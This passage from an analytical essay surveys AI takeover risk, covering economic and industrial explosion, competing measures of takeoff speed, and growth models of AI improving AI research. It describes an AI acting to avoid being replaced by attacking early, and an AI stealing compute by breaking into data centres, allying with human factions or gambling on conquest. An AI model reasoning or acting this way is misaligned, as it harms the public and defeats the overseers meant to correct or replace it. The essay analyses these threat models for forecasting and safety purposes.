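Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent them from giving AI dangerous power. Humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology now let them change the planet's climate, and AI adds to both. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. They accept that machines have a decisive advantage in tasks where speed matters,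 such as chess, but think few real tasks are like that. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes much more of speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that imitating a single firing of a neuron used up a thousand of those switches. A machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person:

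1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

At that speed, it would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. This figure comes from comparing hardware and isn't a forecast of how fast any actual AI will think, but even a hundredfold advantage would matter in a conflict. If the AI's opponents met once a week to discuss its last move, a hundredfold advantage would give it nearly two years of thinking time between meetings.

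The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that their AI is loyal and nearly as good as the one they face. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another discussion from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant described a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program called Rybka, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish 5, the strongest program of the day. People resisting the most capable AI in the world might likewise have to rely on an older one. They could use a copy of the same AI, but it would probably have the same goals as their opponent.

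In *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), Magnus Vinding doubts that any single system could race ahead, because growth depends on the whole economy. If a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. To get more, they would have to improve the mines, factories and power stations that everyone else is already trying to improve. Vinding therefore argues that the question of whether an intelligence explosion is possible is effectively a question about whether economic growth can explode. He grants that world economic growth has accelerated rapidly in the past, but thinks recent trends give reason to doubt that it will do so again.

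His argument applies to resources that someone has to produce. An AI could also steal existing ones, for instance by breaking into a data centre and running copies of itself there. Responding to a similar suggestion in the reading-group discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that theft is only worthwhile for an AI that is better at it than everyone else. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war. He argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's without serious consequences. He thought a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

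### How fast AI-run industry could grow

Vinding asks whether the economy can explode, and it might if machines replace human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present-day technology the robots and factories together could build a copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage, which is much more speculative, would use nanotechnology, very small machines that build things to precise designs.

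Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure for the second stage using US government data from 2017. The tables show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each holds. In his model, Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time.

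That is extremely fast compared with today's economy, which takes decades to double. Binder's explanation is that we now consume about four-fifths of what we make, because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. If workers could be manufactured too, there would be a reason to keep building. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

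Suppose an AI controls a million robots, along with enough mines, power stations and factories to make more. If their number doubles every T years, then after t years there will be 1 million × 2^(t/T) of them. Binder's estimates for different conditions give the following results:

| Conditions | Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | 1 year | 32 million | about 1 billion |
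| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months | 8 million | 64 million |
| No fossil fuels | about 2 years | about 6 million | 32 million |

Building the first million robots would take some time. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the world's output of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. Output of robots of all kinds was doubling only about every three years. Most parts are fairly easy to get, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, is currently enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the 2025 growth rate, production would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

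Electricity would also limit growth at first. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double once AI can do all human cognitive work, and another two years to double again. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but he thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. He also does not think that a few jobs only people can do would prevent explosive growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it required more workers.

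Binder's calculation is a good reply to the claim that past growth rates rule out faster ones, since human labour was scarce throughout the past. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the yearly doubling begins only when AI can do all work such as running mines and building chip factories, and no AI can yet do either without people.

A small project would take a long time to take over the world, even if it doubled every year. The reading group discussed an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. That is a little over 13 doublings, so it would take more than 13 years, and Christiano noted that the project would still have only a modest share of world output. Mines and factories are hard to hide, and a government could seize them long before then.

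A large country starts from a much better position. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, which could include weapons. An AI could gain more from running such a country's industry than from secretly building its own.

### Whether an opponent could stop it

In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each led a few hundred Spanish soldiers against an empire of millions and won. A member of the reading group cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Others objected that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local people had fought for the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending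 up in charge.

The Spanish conquests show that a small force can defeat a divided opponent. They are less informative about what would happen if most governments recognised a common threat and worked together against it.

The group also argued about the years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One member thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing capacity, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If that is right, a large technological lead over a determined opponent may not be decisive. But a third member pointed out that an AI might accept a gamble that the American government would not. If it cared enough about what it could gain, it might take the risk even if destruction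 were as likely as victory.

An AI's most capable opponents might be other AIs. Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk that people would be too slow to monitor AIs directly, so AIs should monitor one another under a kind of constitution that each had an interest in upholding. The fifth premise would then be false as long as no AI became much stronger than the others and the AIs did not join forces against people. Neither condition is guaranteed, and it is uncertain whether the AIs would join forces, as it is with Karnofsky's millions of copies.

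### Catastrophe without world domination

An AI could kill a great many people in a failed attempt to take over the world. Sotala therefore defines a lower threshold, a *major strategic advantage*, as any set of advantages, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause at least ten million deaths.

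An AI could cross the threshold for a major strategic advantage well before it became superintelligent. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI with average judgement and the launch codes would have a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one, because the other side would fire back.

Both thresholds depend on the defenders as well as the AI. An AI that can design a dangerous virus has a major advantage over a world that needs a year to produce a vaccine, but perhaps none over a world that can detect the outbreak immediately and protect everyone within days. Better defences would raise the threshold for a major advantage, and letting them decay would lower it. The decisive threshold is also higher when opponents have secure computers, weapons that the AI cannot disable and the ability to act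 together, because they are harder to dominate.

The AI's goals affect how much advantage it needs before it acts against people. If it wants to control the world, it needs enough strength to defeat everyone. Sotala points out that it might only want more autonomy, or protection from a stronger AI, and it could try for either with much less strength.

The timing of an attack also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance after another year of preparation. If nothing else changed, it would do better to wait. But suppose there is also a 90% chance that within the year a rival AI will strike first or the developer will replace this one with a newer model. Waiting then gives it only a 5% chance of success (10% × 50%), so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. In a scenario that Sotala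 calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs reason like this, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The turmoil could also make it harder for governments to cooperate and plan, leaving them less able to deal with the next AI.

The same arithmetic suggests that rewarding the AI for cooperating could make an attack less attractive. If the AI were certain to get 20% of what it wants by cooperating, and would get nothing from a failed attack, cooperating would be worth more to it than a 10% chance of getting everything. This would work only if the AI expected people to keep their side of the bargain, and an AI confident of winning would have no reason to accept the offer.

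## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

How much people can do about a dangerous AI depends partly on how long they have before it becomes more capable than they are. Researchers usually discuss this by asking whether takeoff will be fast or slow, but they use those words for at least three things: how long takeoff lasts, whether AI's abilities rise smoothly or in jumps, and whether one project or many take part. Even people who only care about its length may disagree about when it starts and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for deciding that takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

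### Length, smoothness and the number of projects

A takeoff's smoothness depends on how predictable each step is, not on how long the takeoff lasts. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, calls progress continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it breaks from the trend. For example, computer processors have improved fairly steadily, whereas the atomic bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power.

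How long a takeoff lasts doesn't determine how smooth it is. AI might improve a little every day and still go from human level to superintelligence in three months. Or it might hardly improve for five years, leap ahead in a week because of one discovery, and then stall for another five. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares smooth, rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

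Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. The online essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. "Slow" is confusing because a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sharp one. AI that becomes useful early can start helping with research years before a system that is useless until a final breakthrough.

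The length of a takeoff affects how many projects go through it together, because a head start matters more in a short takeoff. If one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and takeoff lasts ten years, the two will have similar AI almost throughout. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader will have superintelligence before its rival has human-level AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slow takeoff would give developers time to license copies of their AI to others, and competitors time to build alternatives.

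But a short takeoff doesn't guarantee a single winner. In Bostrom's diagram of takeoff, one project's AI climbs past a flat line that marks humanity's combined intellectual ability. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, took the flat line to mean that the project shares none of its innovations and that everyone else's tools hardly improve in the meantime. If the project sold its AI to the public, as companies do now, the rest of the world would become more capable too.

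### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. He reserves "fast" for takeoffs that last minutes, hours or days, so one that lasts nine months counts as moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use similar milestones but call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, which includes the nine-month case.

Bostrom also set a very high endpoint for takeoff, "strong superintelligence". According to *Superintelligence 6*, his diagram places this above the point where a single AI matches all of human civilisation. An AI that outperformed every individual lawyer, engineer and scientist could still fall well short of it. Takeoff would therefore last longer by his measure than by one that ends at the level of the best individuals.

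The starting point is harder to identify. Current AI is far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others, so two people could date the arrival of human-level AI years apart. A single number doesn't solve this problem. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability. He also warns that AI may stop improving at work that a computer can't check automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. AI could then become far more efficient and still be worse than people at some things.

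### Milestones in automating AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, divides takeoff into smaller steps, most of which concern AI research itself:

- An *automated coder* can do all of an AI company's coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe it as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to code.
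- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the rest of AI research too, including choosing experiments and learning from them. For Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
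- A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
- A *superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions of the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher compare AI working alone to people working without AI. A company with an automated coder could therefore still employ engineers, because the two together might do better than either alone. The definition also limits the automated coder to 5% of the company's computing capacity. Without that limit, an AI that needed every chip the company owned would qualify, even though it would leave none for experiments.

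Under this definition of superintelligence, if the median professional scored 100 on a scale of skill and the best human scored 130, an AI would have to score 190 to qualify. Most jobs have no such scale, so people could disagree about whether an AI had met the definition.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, measures from the same starting point to top-expert-dominating AI, and assumes this period will last 18 months at full speed. If superintelligence took another six months, the same takeoff would last two years by the AI Futures Project's measure.

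### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures an earlier stage, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020.

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing capacity to replace everyone doing the task. An insurer's claims handling counts once AI could take it over under these conditions, even if the insurer keeps its staff.

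Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. One success, such as driverless vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He gets this figure from total output of about $100 trillion, of which about half pays for human labour:

$100 trillion × 1/2 × 20% = $10 trillion

This measure stops roughly where Bostrom's starts. Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about how long AI will take to go from being hugely useful to matching people. He also thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, Bostrom's measure starts only once AI is already dangerous. Davidson's measure is hard to apply, though, because it is difficult to tell what share of cognitive tasks AI could do,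 and the tasks change as new kinds of work appear.

### Doublings of world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth, which avoids having to define human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, even slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

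Gradual progress in AI could still count as fast on this test. The online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might have little effect on the economy until it was just about to transform it. A reply to the essay answers with a simple model in which AI can do any work a person can, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much:

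1 + 1 = 2, and a year later 1 + 3 = 4

AI output grew 81-fold in the four years before it equalled human output. That growth alone nearly doubled world output, and ordinary growth would take it past double. The four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow.

If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, world output would double in the year when AI went from one-eighth of human output to ten-eighths. World output would have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that, even counting ordinary growth of 3% a year, so takeoff would be fast.

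World output is relatively easy to measure, but it may be a poor measure of what AI can do. Davidson points out that AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks held back the economy. An AI that broke into a military network might not affect output until it used its access.

### Years of technical progress per calendar year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Her unit is a year of progress at the average pace of the last 20 years or so. She supposes that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many such years of progress the fields would then make in each calendar year.

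People who expect a fast takeoff think AI improving its own software would become vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changed. They expect it would then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but it has to automate the physical work too, including everything involved in making and powering its chips. We would see changes in the physical world before AI had fully automated science. Even so, Cotra thinks the world would become unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

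She suspects that most people who are sceptical of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff. They may think AI will make research modestly faster, or only keep it from slowing down. On her scale, that would mean about one year of progress per year, or slightly more.

### One scenario on five clocks

Suppose AI takes over all AI research in January 2028, when it is also about as good as a capable person at most other intellectual work. It is superintelligent by October, but factories and physical technology change little until 2032.

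Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2027 and all of them by October 2028. Suppose also that the automated coder arrives in July 2027 and that world output grows by 3% a year until 2032.

| Measure | What it records | Fast or slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 9 months | Moderate |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to superintelligence | 15 months | Fairly fast |
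| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 21 months | Fairly fast |
| Christiano: doublings of world output | 13% growth in the four years to 2032 | Undecided |
| Cotra: progress in physical technology | About one year per calendar year until 2032 | No takeoff yet |

"Fairly fast" here means faster than the central estimates given by Davidson (about three years) and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (between one and three years). Neither Davidson nor the AI Futures Project sets a cutoff between fast and slow.

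Davidson's result depends on the supply of chips as well as on AI's intelligence. If there weren't enough chips to replace every office worker until October 2030, he would measure a takeoff of 45 months, even though AI would already have been superintelligent for two years.

Christiano's test could not classify the takeoff as fast or slow until at least the end of 2032, more than four years after superintelligence arrived. Takeoff would count as fast if output doubled during 2032. If output instead grew by 20% a year from 2032 through 2035, it would double over those four years, and takeoff would count as slow unless output had already doubled within a single year.

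The scenario also falls between Cotra's fast and slow views. Software improves as quickly as in the fast view, but the superintelligence then goes more than three years without changing much in the physical world. Perhaps its owners keep it from building anything, or perhaps the first robots and factories take that long to build. In late 2031, someone who looked only at factories would conclude that the sceptics had been right, although a superintelligence had been running for three years. In this case, Christiano's and Cotra's measures would detect the takeoff much too late to help anyone decide when to strengthen oversight.

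### Agreeing on the date but not the danger

A decade ago, arguments about extreme AI risk were often about whether human-level AI was decades or more than a century away. Cotra observes that even relatively sceptical people now often expect it within ten years. She thinks the main disagreement is now about how quickly AI will transform the world after it reaches human level.

Two people might both expect AI to automate science in 2028 but disagree about how fast technology will then advance. One expects one and a half times the old pace, and the other expects 400 times. If a country is six months ahead in AI, and that lead carries over fully into weapons research, the first person would expect it to be nine months ahead in weapons technology, while the second would expect it to be 200 years ahead, which would probably be enough to impose its will on every other country.

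They would also disagree about deliberately slowing AI down. The first person would expect a delay of a year or two to mostly postpone useful inventions. The second would think it could, as Cotra puts it, give people time to get used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

Some people who agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive may mean different things by the term. Cotra thinks that people who expect it within a year or two often have a milder version in mind. They therefore expect a longer takeoff, because they start measuring it from an earlier point. One person might measure from when AI can do most office tasks, and another from when it can run a laboratory without help.

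Cotra is guessing what the sceptics believe, and she offers no survey to support her account. It seems right about many of them, but takeoff speed can't explain the whole disagreement. Thorstad, for example, questions whether AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, and someone could share that doubt while expecting a very fast takeoff. Someone who expects physical technology to advance slowly may also have good reason to worry, because a misaligned AI could do great harm with existing computer networks, laboratories and weapons.

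## How AI that improves AI could cause a fast takeoff

The main reason to expect takeoff to last months rather than decades is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Each improvement might then bring the next one sooner, until years of progress took only weeks. But the gains might instead shrink with each round, and the acceleration would then fade.

### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

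1. An AI company puts its AI to work on AI research, which adds to the labour of its human researchers.
2. The extra labour finds better ways to build and run AI, such as a training method that needs less computing power.
3. The company uses these methods to build a new AI that is cheaper to run or better at research.
4. The new AI takes over the research. If it is cheaper to run, the same computers can run more copies of it. If it is better at research, each copy gets more done.

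Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An AI that helps design next year's model doesn't improve itself, but recursive improvement only requires that the new model be better at designing AI than the one before it.

AI could also design better chips, but a new chip takes years to go from design to data centre, while a company can start using better software almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a *software-driven* intelligence explosion, in which the company keeps the same computers and all the improvement comes from better data, algorithms and code.

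Older technologies have had feedback loops too, since engineers use computers to design better computers. AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A faster computer saves a chip designer some time, but it doesn't produce more chip designers. If AI did all the research, software that ran twice as efficiently would double the number of researchers.

### The standard growth model

Several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology. In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and L is the amount of research labour. The equation gives the rate at which A rises, dA/dt, and allows for two kinds of diminishing returns.

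Researchers may duplicate each other's work, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The equation therefore uses L^λ instead of L. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

*Ideas get harder to find* because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. The equation represents this with the factor A^(1−β). If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, that percentage drops by about a quarter each time A doubles.

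Putting these together gives:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that represents each researcher's productivity. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones's answer was that the number of researchers grows with the population.

AI would supply labour in a different way. Suppose AI does all the research, on computers with a total capacity of C. The amount of labour is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same machines. Substituting this for L gives:

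dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's computers stay the same, whether efficiency gains speed up or slow down depends on the exponent 1 + λ − β. The table shows three cases, and in each the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| λ | β | Exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years | Slowing |
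| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Exponential |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | Runaway |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With an exponent of 0.8, efficiency still reaches that level, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With an exponent of 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the point at which efficiency would become infinite a *singularity*. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literally infinite result. Something would break the pattern first, but efficiency could rise a very long way before then.

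Ord uses r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the *returns to research effort*. Either number determines which of these cases applies. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns are 1.5. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so the two definitions give the same answer on whether progress accelerates.

The returns and the exponent can suggest very different amounts of acceleration. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, the returns would still be 1.5, but the exponent only 1.02. Each doubling would then take about 99% as long as the one before, and nobody would notice the acceleration for years.

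The model also covers only growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to gains in ability by assuming that these gains increase the effective number of researchers proportionally. They admit that this assumption is questionable, and it could be wrong in either direction. For example, one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the model understates the effect of better AI.

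### How the time for each round limits growth

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to finish building a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the *generation time*. His main result is that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

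If every round of improvement takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the additions are. Reaching infinity in a finite time would require infinitely many rounds.

Endless rounds of AI improvement could in principle all finish in a finite time, because an endless series of numbers can have a finite sum. Rounds lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all be over within a year. But rounds lasting one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on would never all be over, because although they also shrink towards zero, they do so too slowly to keep their sum below any limit.

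Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Even enormous improvements in each generation will not produce a singularity if the generation times shrink too slowly. When the times shrink fast enough, small and dwindling improvements will produce one, but only if their sum has no limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three:

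2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
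| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |

The two cases are identical until three months before the singularity. After that, with the minimum in place, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows sixteenfold every year (2⁴ = 16) and never becomes infinite.

Sixteenfold growth every year would still be extraordinary, and Ord does not find his result reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration stopped there, each year would bring a decade of progress. He considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over from people and generation times fell, hold at a fast, steady rate once those times reached their minimum, and then level off as AI approached some ceiling.

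How long each round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, while better training takes months and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would probably run out of gains quickly, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

His analysis also implies that a singularity is hard to predict from a few months of data. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, growth that keeps accelerating always ends in a singularity. But the same figures also fit a curve that stays finite at every date, so to predict a singularity, people would also need to know how far the generation time could fall.

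### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimated λ/β for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Doubling the total research effort raises efficiency about 2.3-fold at 1.2 and about 3.7-fold at 1.9.

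These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. But the ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, where progress would fade.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved them. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Software efficiency was roughly tripling each year, while OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it made up about that share of research spending. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the combined growth rate of the inputs gives returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

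Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, these gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which here is A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
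3. The rate becomes ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings.
4. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Adding up nine of them gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

About a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research, AI would therefore be progressing ten times as fast as it is now. This assumes that the returns stay the same and that nothing else limits progress.

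A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ should be 1 or less. One explanation is that computing power was growing rapidly over the same years, so the estimates of researchers' contribution include progress that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the returns look too high. If λ were 1 and the returns were unchanged, progress would reach the tenfold pace in about 23 months, which is not very different. But if the true returns were 0.96, as the OpenAI figures suggest, progress would slow.

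### Whether computing power would run short

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough spare chips to run a hundred experiments at a time, most of them would have to wait.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, as when careful planning lets a team run fewer experiments. When σ is below 1, more of one input helps little without more of the other, just as a thousand extra drivers are little use without more taxis.

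Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software-driven explosion requires in each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be greater than β, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of the research input. If that share is one-third, λ has to be more than three times β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

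Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As researchers became more expensive relative to computing, the companies used more computing per employee, and the size of that shift indicates how well one replaces the other. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But counting only experiments close in size to the companies' largest models gave a σ of about zero, which would rule out an explosion unless β was negative.

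Neither estimate is strong evidence. They rest on 27 data points, and one check, which calculated the price of computing differently, lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when that number changes.

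In the middle case, σ is 1. If computing then accounts for two-thirds of the research input, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of the returns should be divided by three. This lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, so progress fades instead of exploding.

Even so, progress could speed up a lot before levelling off. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in which σ is a little below 1, about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster. If the formula gives labour and computing equal weight, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes it about ten times faster. Mathematically this is not an explosion, because the pace levels off. But at ten times the pace, a company would make years of progress in months, which is what most people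 worry about.

Better software might also relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they could run, neither would limit the other. The requirement would again be only that λ is greater than β. But this argument fails if a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest training run, because more efficient software would make the largest models more powerful, and the experiments would have to grow to match.

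The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for big ones. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which suggests that small experiments are often enough. But some of the best ideas help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it uses little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in an extreme case of this kind, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless training runs kept growing.

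Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by experiment, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Few organisations could test whether the discoveries work at the largest scale, because that takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

Companies would also soon have more computing power, because better AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which they can spend on chips. This feedback loop is slower than the software one because it requires building chips and data centres.

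### Data, human tasks and long training runs

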